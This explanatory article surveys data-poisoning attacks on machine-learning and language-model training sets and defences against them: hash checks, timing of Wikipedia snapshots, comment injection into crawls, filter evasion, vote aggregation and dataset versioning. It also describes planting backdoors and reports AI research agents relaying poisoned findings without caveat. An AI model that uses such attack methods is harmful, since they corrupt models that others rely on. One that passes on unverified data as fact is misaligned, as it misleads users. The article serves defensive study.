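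To get that figure, the researchers used the end of each range of possible copying times that was least favourable to the attacker, and allowed one attempt per article. But they also assumed, in the attacker's favour, that Wikipedia would not block or slow down an account making huge numbers of edits, and that the attacker would know the best timing adjustment, which the researchers chose with hindsight. They made no edits to Wikipedia and doubt that anyone could reach 6.5% in practice. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through, about one in 15. At that rate, planting 250 documents would take about 3,800 edits.

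Smaller editions were often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

### Comparing hashes

The most direct defence against split-view poisoning is for the publisher to add a cryptographic hash of each image to the list. If *x* is the original file, the list contains *h* = *H*(*x*), where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The downloader receives a file *x′*, computes *H*(*x′*) and discards the file if the result differs from *h*. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the check catches any change made after the publisher computed *h*.

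To detect a swapped image, a hash must be computed from the image itself, soon after the image is collected. LAION-5B once came with hashes of each image's web address and caption, which would still match after someone swapped the image. A hash computed long after collection could match an image that an attacker had already replaced. The downloader also has to trust whoever maintains the list of hashes.

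The check's main drawback is that it also rejects harmless changes. If a website resizes a photograph or saves it in a more compact form, the hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues compared the Conceptual Captions 3M pictures downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. If the invented team had bought a list of 2,000,000 addresses that aged in the same way, about 1,760,000 would still return a picture, but only about 670,000 would pass a strict check.

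Some of the rejected pictures would have been useless anyway. The researchers tested this on FaceScrub and PubFig, two older datasets of celebrity faces, by training a classifier on pictures whose hashes matched and testing it on pictures whose hashes no longer matched. It correctly identified 88.2% of the altered FaceScrub pictures but only 46.8% of the altered PubFig ones, so most of the altered FaceScrub pictures were probably still usable. Some PubFig addresses now returned a placeholder or a photograph with a watermark across the face. Others returned the right photograph at a new size, so the coordinates for the face no longer matched its position. The loss of useful data is therefore smaller than the rejection rate and varies a good deal between datasets.

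A perceptual hash, such as the one included in COYO-700M, is meant to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, so checking it would keep more of the harmless images. However, an attacker can adjust a malicious picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the check protects better against accidental changes than against attacks. A team that can't discard two-thirds of its data might accept the images that match exactly and screen the rest separately.

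### Adoption since 2023

Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes of their images. They also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Hashes help only if downloaders check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. LAION-400M's hashes were optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to many users preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

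The 2024 version of the study added three datasets that came out after the first version, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, and none of them provided cryptographic hashes. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION removed 2,236 links by matching them against hashes of known illegal content. This removes links to known illegal content but doesn't establish that the remaining links still return their original images.

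Users may settle for a weaker check. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 images from a filtered subset of the replacement dataset after testing that the URLs were well formed and that the servers responded, but an attacker's server would pass both tests.

There is little evidence on domain expiry since 2022. The 2024 version found that 0.09% to 0.24% of the data in the three newer datasets was on expired domains. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, an informal write-up, checked part of Conceptual Captions in October 2023 and still found cheap expired domains for sale, but gave no total. Figures on dead links can't replace a count of expired domains, because an address can fail while its owner keeps the domain, and a domain that an attacker has bought may still work.

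The security company Infoblox counted roughly 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly one in five of all new registrations, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. The article is about scams and malware, and does not show that anyone bought a domain to poison a dataset.

Some publishers avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this with copyright-free images, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) introduces a similar collection of openly licensed images. Publishers without the right to redistribute their images still depend on links.

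### Randomising or delaying snapshots

A hash cannot stop frontrunning, because the publisher would compute it from a snapshot that already contains the malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues instead proposed two timing changes.

One defence is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when a program will reach a given page. If editors take an average time Δ to undo vandalism and the snapshot takes time *T*, the protected share is roughly 1 − Δ/*T*, or about 90% when Δ is 2.5 hours and *T* is 24 hours. The study leaves the benefit of randomising unclear, because the remaining 10% is larger than the 6.5% estimated for the attack itself, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, and the 10% comes from an average that a few very slow reversions pull up.

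The other proposal, a delay, has better support. The site copies each page, holds the copy for a day, applies any corrections that trusted editors make in that time, and then releases it. In the researchers' data, editors had undone about 50% of eventually reverted edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would cut the vandalism that survives the first five minutes to a fifth. The site should ignore other editors' changes during the wait, because an attacker could use them to remove good material.

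Neither change would help much with rarely visited articles or languages with few editors. Both also depend on someone recognising a malicious edit, which is difficult if it reads like an ordinary sentence.

### Crawls without a trusted first copy

The curator's original download of an image list can serve as a reference for checking later downloads, but an ordinary web crawl has no such reference. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models, makes a new crawl of billions of pages about once a month. Nobody has reviewed those pages, and legitimate pages change constantly, so a difference between two visits is not a sign of tampering. A hash of the stored file would match even if the page was already malicious when the crawler visited.

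Attackers do not even need to own a page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined public comments as a way in. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in stored copies of the pages with text of their own and put the pages through the tools that developers use to prepare training data. The text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the later filters. Multiplying the three rates gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page reaches the training data:

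0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But they posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters that might remove a comment before the crawler arrives. Text in automatically placed advertisements did not reach the training data, because the crawler doesn't capture it.

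They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, which made the models more likely to prefer that company. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and a model of 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This result is more reassuring than Hu and colleagues' finding that command-running backdoors survived post-training in their larger models, though the company preference was a different behaviour and involved no trigger.

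A developer without a trusted copy could require a claim or an image-caption pair to appear on many independent sites before accepting it. Carlini and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. If an attacker controls 1% of sites and the developer requires three, the chance that the attacker controls all three is one in a million (0.01³) if the sites are truly independent, but 1% if one owner runs them all.

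The rule's main weakness is that separate sites may not be independent sources. TechRadar describes a single group that controls more than 10,000 domains, and an attacker can post the same comment on many legitimate sites. The rule would also discard true information that appears in only one place, such as a local news report. It seems better suited to checking widely repeated facts than to filtering a whole crawl.

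### Lookalike and re-registered dataset names

Downloading a complete dataset from a public hub avoids the problem of changing links, but the user still has to request the right dataset. On most hubs, a dataset's address combines an account name with a dataset name. An attacker can register an account name spelled almost the same as the original publisher's, or upload an altered copy of a popular dataset under a name that suggests an improved version.

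If a publisher deletes or renames an account and the hub lets someone else take the old name, scripts that still use that name may also download the new owner's files. Pinning an exact version, or comparing the file with a saved hash, would reveal the change. First-time users have no earlier version or hash to check against, so they need to confirm the account through the dataset's paper or the publisher's own website.

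Download counts are poor evidence that a dataset is genuine. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, found that three of the four hosting platforms they used, all except GitHub, counted downloads by the dataset's owner. An attacker can therefore make a fake dataset look popular, and may also raise its search ranking.

### AI agents that choose their own data

Gyevnár and colleagues tested how poisoned data affects AI agents that choose datasets themselves. The agents searched for datasets, analysed them and wrote up conclusions for a scientist who had asked an honest question, but they did not train on the poisoned data. The researchers call the attack indirect data poisoning because the attacker never interacts with the agent directly.

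The researchers took existing data on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made altered copies. Some copies had invented rows, others had changed values, and all came with misleading documentation. For each topic, one version contradicted the finding of the original data and another exaggerated it. They uploaded the copies to private repositories and altered the platforms' responses so that the repositories looked public to the agents. A different member of the team wrote the research questions, none of which mentioned a dataset.

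Three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 450 runs. They downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84.2% of runs and reported its false findings without any caveat in 49.6% (62.0% for the Gemini agent, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for GPT-5.5). They flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to a mistake rather than manipulation. Poisoning that contradicted the original finding succeeded about as often as poisoning that exaggerated it.

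Asking for a critical analysis reduced false conclusions, from 61.3% of runs with a short, neutral question to 26.7% with a long, critical one. This was partly because the critical wording changed the agents' searches and methods, so they more often failed to find the poisoned data or set it aside as unsuitable. It did not reliably make them better at detecting that the data was poisoned. In some runs, an agent questioned the genuine dataset because the fake one's documentation criticised it. One agent wrongly credited the fake dataset with being pre-registered, meaning that the study's plan was on public record before the study began.

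The researchers ran 450 more trials to compare two protections against the short question alone. The first instructed the agent to behave as a rigorous, sceptical scientist. The second kept that instruction and added an audit with five checks: look for credible papers that use the dataset, check signs of reputation such as downloads, search for statistical anomalies, compare the data with related datasets, and consider whether someone has manipulated it.

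| Condition | Agent used the poisoned data | False findings reached the report, with or without caveats | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question only | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Sceptical scientist | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Sceptical scientist and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the sceptical instruction, 16.7% of runs still produced false findings without a caveat. With the audit, none of 150 runs did, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The audit also advised against using a genuine dataset in three cases, which the researchers report as a false-positive rate of 2%.

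Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor that an agent would rate a dataset as high risk, followed by statistical oddities such as impossible values. The explicit warning about manipulation may have made the agents more suspicious in general, but the researchers did not test its effect separately.

The audit requires few resources and the improvement is large, so it seems well worth adopting for agents that fetch their own data. However, the test was easy because the researchers planted only one poisoned version at a time and all the data was in tables. An attacker who knew about the checks could remove the obvious oddities and upload several fake datasets that agreed with one another.

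## Screening data for poison before training

Supplier 17's file passes every check on its origin and download, so the team can find its 250 poisoned records only by examining the records or testing how they affect a model.

### Reading a sample

The simplest method is for a person to read some of the records. If *p* is the poisoned share of the data and the person reads *n* records at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned record is about

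1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *n* = 1,000, this gives the 12% chance mentioned earlier for the whole dataset (*p* = 0.000125) and the 99% chance for Supplier 17's delivery (*p* = 0.005). For a 95% chance, the person would need to read about 24,000 records from the whole dataset but only about 600 from Supplier 17.

A clean sample is weak evidence that the dataset is clean. If a random sample of 1,000 records contains no poison, the full dataset could still plausibly contain up to about 6,000 poisoned records (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

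The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every poisoned record they see. A reader who notices only one in five has a 63% chance of catching Supplier 17 by reading 1,000 of its records, and a 2.5% chance by reading 1,000 from the whole dataset. Sampling takes little effort and is worth doing, but mainly when the team already has a reason to suspect someone.

### Leaving out one source at a time

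*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to find suspect data automatically. The method requires a small set of trusted records, perhaps ones checked by hand, and reliable information about where every other record came from.

1. Group the untrusted records by source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all of them except one group.
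3. Test both models on the trusted records.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, drop the group permanently.
5. Repeat for the next group.

Earlier methods, such as Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), test the effect of individual records. One record seldom changes a model enough to measure, and RONI needs at least one training run per record. Testing groups of records makes the effect easier to see and would reduce the hypothetical team's training runs from 2,000,000 to about 40.

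A team with no trusted records has to test the models on data that may itself be poisoned. For this case, the researchers randomly split each source's records into a training half and an evaluation half. When they judge a source, they leave its records out of both halves so that it cannot influence its own evaluation.

Researchers showed why this matters with a small simulation. Each of 200 legitimate points had a value *x* and a label, which was usually 1 if *x* was positive and 0 if it was negative. A dishonest source then added 30 points with the label 0, ten at *x* = 10 and twenty at *x* = 1. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that here chooses a cut-off on *x*. The correct cut-off was 0, but the classifier trained on the poisoned data put it at 2.84. Removing the poison from the half of the data used for training brought the cut-off back to −0.20.

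| Dishonest source's points in the training half | Dishonest source's points in the evaluation half | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 82% |
| Removed | Kept | 78% |
| Removed | Removed | 93% |

The repaired model was better but scored worse in the second row because the evaluation half still contained false labels at *x* = 1, which only the poisoned model's predictions matched. A team that cleaned only its training half would have concluded that the dishonest source was useful.

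In the main experiments, simulated devices supplied data to a support vector machine that sorted points into two classes, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Compromised devices sent only poison, and honest devices sent only good data. "Perfect detection" means the researchers trained the model on only the good data.

| Records per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Testing by source | Perfect detection |
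|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

With 10 records per device and 20% of devices compromised, testing by source recovered well over half of the lost accuracy, while RONI recovered almost none. But with 50 records per device and 10% compromised, testing by source reduced accuracy to 83.4%, from the 85.8% achieved by training on everything. Baracaldo and colleagues attribute results of this kind to false alarms, which do more damage when each one discards all of an honest device's data.

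The rule in step 4 probably makes false alarms more likely, because any improvement, however small, is enough to reject a group. Removing one of 40 suppliers takes away only 2.5% of the hypothetical team's data and may barely affect accuracy, so the team could reject an honest supplier by chance. The team could require a minimum improvement or repeat each comparison several times.

The trusted set also has to be large enough. In one experiment with 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned, the defence gave no benefit until the trusted set had about 120 points, and its detection was nearly perfect at 280. Against a different attack, on images of handwritten digits, 90 trusted points were enough for a large improvement.

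A more serious limitation is that the method assumes an attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, calls such attacks indiscriminate poisoning and distinguishes them from targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify particular inputs, and from backdoors. Neither of these has to lower accuracy on ordinary test records. If Supplier 17's records plant a backdoor, the models trained with and without them will score about the same, and the method will probably clear Supplier 17.

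The experiments were also easier than the team's problem in some respects. The models were small, and each device's data was either all good or all bad, whereas 99.5% of Supplier 17's records are good. The researchers left colluding sources to future work, and they used only the small simulation to test the version without trusted records. Forty training runs may be practical for a classifier, but not for a large language model.

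### Discarding unusual records

Many screening methods ignore where records came from and look for ones that differ from the rest. This is anomaly detection, and using it to clean a training set is called data sanitisation. The software scores each record by how unusual it is and discards those with the highest scores. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of scoring.

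| Defence | It discards a record that is |
|---|---|
| L2 | far from the average of its class |
| Slab | far from its class average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | hard for a model trained on the whole dataset to fit |
| SVD | poorly described by the main patterns of variation in the data |
| k-NN | far from its five nearest neighbours |

These filters stopped all the existing attacks that the researchers tried, most of which had been designed without considering defences. The researchers then designed three attacks to get past the filters. One idea was to place poisoned points close together, so that a nearest-neighbour filter would not flag them as outliers. This works less well against filters based on class averages, since a few points hardly move an average. For those filters, the attack searches for the most damaging points within the distance the filter permits.

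The defender discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rate still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron dataset of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on a dataset of film reviews. Koh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one in each class and repeated many times, to do as much damage as a more varied set. The attacker can get around deduplication by adding a little random noise to each copy.

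This attacker had considerable advantages. It knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure, while Supplier 17 knows little beyond its own records. In the team's dataset, 3% would be 60,000 records, more than a single supplier delivers. The attacked models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than modern neural networks. The poison also had to fool only software, so a poisoned email could be a jumble of words that a human reader would spot. Although the study doesn't show that anomaly filters are useless, it does show that a filter's success against attacks designed without it in mind is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who expects it.

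### Quality filters for web text and code

Developers of large language models already run web data through automatic filters, which remove pages in the wrong language, near-duplicates and text that looks like junk. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such filters also remove poison that opponents of AI have put online. One of their sources was Poison Fountain, a service that sends web crawlers text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors.

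Zhang and colleagues found fabricated facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the service's code samples, but 93.6% of the samples passed the filters built for StarCoder2, an open code-writing model. The pass rate for real code from GitHub was 95.0%. They also tested crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share of tarpit pages that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. They conclude that the filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

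The researchers found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. This is a tiny amount, and the documents do not appear to share a trigger, so the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does not apply to them directly. But their presence shows that pages from hostile websites can reach training sets, and that quality filters do little to stop them.

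### Filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so developers can inspect them more closely. Two measures matter for any filter: recall, the share of the poison it finds, and the false-positive rate, the share of clean records it wrongly flags. When poison is rare, the filter's usefulness depends largely on its false-positive rate. Suppose a filter finds all 250 of the team's poisoned records and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It will flag about 100,000 clean records, so only about one flagged record in 400 will be poisoned. The team might accept losing 5% of its data and delete all the flagged records unread, but checking them by hand would take a long time.

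*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called RFTC that checks the answers in the training examples. A small reference model answers the same questions, and the filter sets aside examples whose answers differ sharply from the model's. It then groups the suspicious answers by similar wording. Poisoned answers tend to form tight groups because they all contain the attacker's message, while clean ones are more varied. The filter therefore keeps the loosest group and discards the others.

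Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine each record's gradient, which describes how training on that record would change the model. They look only at the final layer, which produces the output. A clean record usually pushes this layer in a few main directions. A poisoned record has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response, so its push tends to be more spread out. The filter measures the spread as

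*H* = −(Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ) / log *k*,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the gradient's strength in the *j*th of its *k* strongest directions, with *k* normally set to 16. A value near 0 means that one direction dominates, and a value near 1 means that the strength is spread evenly. The filter looks for two separate peaks in the scores and discards the records on the high side of the valley between them. If it finds no clear valley, as would probably happen when only one record in 8,000 is poisoned, it uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7.

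A simpler approach is to discard text with high perplexity. Chen and colleagues used an older filter of this kind, ONION, for comparison. It removes each word in turn and checks whether the perplexity falls, which can expose a rare word inserted as a trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poisoned training examples. These were offered as a way to raise scores on popular benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

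The last column of the table applies each false-positive rate to a dataset the size of the invented team's.

| Filter and test | Poison found | Clean records wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged in 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFTC on poisoned data (Chen and colleagues) | 96–99.8% | 0.0% | Under 1,000 |
| RFTC on wholly clean data | No poison present | 0.04–9.4% | 800–188,000 |
| ONION on rare-word triggers | 100% | 59–85% | 1.2–1.7 million |
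| GradSentry on WebQA, a question-answering dataset (Zhao and colleagues) | 100% | About 8–10%, calculated from the published scores | 160,000–190,000 |
| Perplexity filter on MMLU (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | 2.8% | 5% | 100,000 |

RFTC's results on poisoned data look nearly perfect, but poison made up 1% to 5% of that data. Poison makes up only 0.0125% of the team's data, so RFTC's results on clean data are probably a better guide to the false alarms it would raise there. The filter can discard good records even when there is no poison, presumably because it treats every group except the loosest as poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for image-text data, also reports false alarms on collections without poison. RFTC's recall may also fall when poison is scarce. In one test with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, it found only 65.4% of them.

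GradSentry stopped the backdoor in all 16 of its main tests, in each of which 10% of the data was poisoned. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per record on a model with 7 billion parameters, so screening 2,000,000 records would take 11 to 28 hours. Another filter in the same tests missed about a tenth of the poison in WebQA, yet the backdoor still failed. This suggests that a filter need not find every poisoned record. If the team removed nine-tenths of its 250 poisoned records, 25 would remain.

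On MMLU, the perplexity filter did worse than random selection. It found 2.8% of the poison when it flagged 5% of the records, whereas flagging 5% at random would have found about 5%. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, so discarding the most predictable examples might have worked better, but a defender would have to know in advance that the poison was more predictable.

The poison in the GradSentry and RFTC tests was easier to detect because it ended in a fixed, out-of-place message, such as an instruction to click on a link. Filters do much worse when the poison resembles ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poison, and the best missed more than half of it. Draganov and colleagues report that standard filters caught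 every example containing a known trigger, with false-positive rates of 0% to 6%, but none found more than 6% of the team's covert poison.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a successful attack on a formerly clean source must leave a statistical trace, and they devised a test for it that runs in reasonable time. The test is guaranteed only to do better than guessing, and the experiments used images. It also requires a source that was once clean, so it might help if a supplier turned dishonest after several good deliveries, but Supplier 17's first delivery already contained the poison.

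### Voting among separately trained models

If filters cannot reliably find the poison, the team can try to limit its damage. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into *k* separate parts and trains a classifier on each. All *k* models vote on each new input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only that record's content, so an attacker who adds one record cannot move any of the others.

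The method comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee for each individual prediction. Adding or deleting one record changes only one part of the data, so it can change only one model's vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. When the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, no attacker can change the result by adding or deleting up to

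*m* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2⌋

records, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. With 20 models and a vote of 15 to 5, the prediction is safe against any five changes. The certificate can never exceed *k*/2, even if the vote is unanimous.

The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like, a considerable advantage over filters. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without the poison. The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of changes that the method could withstand while still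 classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
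| 39,209 traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to recognise, so even a model trained on 50 of them is often right. On the photographs and traffic signs, using more models made each one so inaccurate that the guarantee also weakened. The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels, as a dishonest annotator might. Every model can then learn from all the unlabelled images, and Levine and Feizi's method withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89.0% accuracy.

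*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees somewhat by reusing each record in several models according to a fixed pattern. There may not be much more to gain, however. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is correct, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learning method.

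The invented team would need at least 500 models, each trained on 4,000 records, to withstand 250 poisoned records, and the models would all have to agree. With only 20 models, the standard method would guarantee nothing. It assigns records more or less at random, so the chance that a given model receives none of the 250 is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million. All 20 models would almost certainly receive poisoned records, about 12 or 13 each.

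The team can get a useful guarantee by assigning whole suppliers to parts instead. Two suppliers go into each part, so every model still trains on 100,000 records, but all of Supplier 17's poison ends up in one part and can corrupt only one vote. The reasoning behind the certificate still holds, but with suppliers counted instead of records. Any prediction with a lead of at least three votes is safe from one dishonest supplier, whether that supplier poisoned 250 records or all 50,000.

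Random assignment could still work better against a small attack. A model that sees only 12 or 13 poisoned records may not learn the backdoor at all, and in experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were too few to plant one in a language model. But the team would have to assume the attacker had planted only a few records, and it has no way of knowing that. Assigning whole suppliers gives up one model, but its guarantee holds however much poison one supplier sends.

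That guarantee depends on reliable supplier records. Someone who controls three suppliers, or delivers under three names, may control three votes. The team also has to keep each existing supplier assigned to the same model when a new one joins. Accuracy may suffer if suppliers specialise. For example, if only one provides records in Portuguese, 19 of the 20 models will vote on Portuguese inputs without having learned from any. The total amount of training stays about the same, but every prediction requires running 20 models. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers to vote on, so it suits the team's classifier much better than a language model that writes free text.

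## Freezing, signing and versioning datasets

Screening results apply only to the files that the team screened. If an intruder later edits a label, or an engineer downloads a file again after its contents have changed, the team will train on data that nobody has checked. Freezing the dataset prevents this in four steps.

1. Store each file under its cryptographic hash, so that a changed file gets a new address instead of replacing the old one.
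2. Pin every training run to one dataset version, and save that version's identifier with the run's settings and results.
3. Sign each new version after screening it.
4. Before training, recompute the hashes and check the signature. If either check fails, stop.

The last step should be automatic. An engineer with a deadline can ignore a warning, so the training program itself should refuse to start.

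### Storing data by its hash

In an ordinary folder, anyone with permission to write can put new contents under an old file name. Content-addressed storage prevents this by deriving the name from the contents. Supplier 17's cleaned file, whose SHA-256 hash begins with e03b, would sit in a folder called e0, with the rest of the hash as its file name. An edited copy would have a different hash, and therefore a different name, so it would not replace the original. Identical files have the same hash, so the store keeps only one copy.

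The command-line tool DVC (Data Version Control) renames each file after its hash and sorts the files into folders by the hash's first two characters, according to its documentation, *Internal Directories and Files*. DVC keeps the data in cloud storage and the version information in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code.

However, the hash is usually MD5, the only option listed in DVC's description of its file format. Attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Datadog's code-checking rule *weak hash algorithm* warns that neither MD5 nor SHA-1 gives any real guarantee of integrity, and recommends SHA-256.

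A dishonest supplier could exploit this weakness by preparing a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, delivering the harmless one for screening and swapping in the other later. The weakness does not help an intruder who wants to replace a file that someone else wrote, because nobody knows a practical way to match the MD5 hash of an existing file. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-59354* describes an MD5 flaw in Dragonfly, a system for distributing files between computers. Versions before 2.1.0 relied partly on MD5, so attackers could substitute malicious files with matching hashes. A team that uses DVC can protect itself by keeping a separate, signed list of SHA-256 hashes.

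### Pinning a training run

A script that requests a Hugging Face dataset by name gets the publisher's latest upload. Adding a label such as "main" or "v1.0" does not guarantee the same contents each time, because "main" is a branch, which moves forward with every update, and "v1.0" is a tag, which publishers can move but normally don't. Rule *B615* in Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems, therefore accepts only the identifier of a commit, which is a saved state of the whole repository.

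Very few projects meet this standard. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. They classed 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and two as safe. The count combines downloads of datasets, models and single files, so it does not show how often people pin datasets. Some projects may be demonstrations that have little need for a fixed version.

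A version pin is most useful if the team can still find it years later. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats a missing model version as a defect in a program and recommends saving the exact identifier with the other details of each run. The same advice applies to dataset versions.

Software can also ignore a pin. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) describes such a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models. Even if an operator pinned a reviewed model version, vLLM would still load some code, weights and image-processing files from an unpinned one. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47155*, vLLM 0.22.0 fixed it.

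Checkmarx's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* describes a related flaw and rates it low in severity. A loading function contacted Hugging Face once to check a repository and again to download it. Without a pin, both requests used the latest version, so if the repository changed between them, the program could use files it had not checked. A program can avoid this by looking up the commit identifier once and using it for both requests. These two flaws affected models, but a dataset loader that fetches files in several requests could have them too.

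When a dataset is a list of image URLs, pinning it fixes only the list, so the team has to store each image under its own hash.

Pinning also keeps out later corrections. If a publisher finds and removes poisoned data, everyone who pinned the earlier version will keep training on that data until they change the pin. A team that pins a dataset therefore has to follow the publisher's announcements, and should screen each new version before moving to it.

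### What version-control tools guarantee

Git, DVC and lakeFS can all store and retrieve dataset versions; lakeFS does so by adding commits and branches to cloud storage. Table formats such as Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg can also do this, by recording the state of a large table after each change.

| Tool | What it guarantees | What an administrator can still do | Extra storage after a small correction |
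|---|---|---|---|
| Git, with its large-file extension | A commit identifier fixes every file and the history before it | Move branches and tags; delete history or stored files | A full copy of each changed large file |
| DVC | A small file in Git records the hash of each data file | Rewrite the Git history; delete or overwrite stored data | A full copy of each changed file |
| lakeFS | A commit retrieves a consistent past state of the whole collection | Change or delete files directly in the cloud store underneath | A full copy of each changed file; new branches cost almost nothing |
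| Delta Lake, Apache Iceberg | A snapshot number retrieves a consistent past state of a table | Remove old snapshots; alter the files that they refer to | New versions of the affected data files, until someone removes the old snapshots |
| Hugging Face revisions | A commit identifier fixes the files in a repository | Move branches and tags; erase the history; delete the repository | The changed parts of files, on Hugging Face's servers |

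For security, versioning tools differ mainly in whether a version's identifier depends on the data. A Git commit identifier is a hash of the files and the previous commit, so nobody can alter an old version without changing its identifier. A table format's snapshot number doesn't depend on the contents of the data files. If an administrator edits one of those files directly, the number stays the same, and the team will notice only if it has saved its own hashes. lakeFS keeps data in cloud storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so someone with direct access to that storage can bypass lakeFS.

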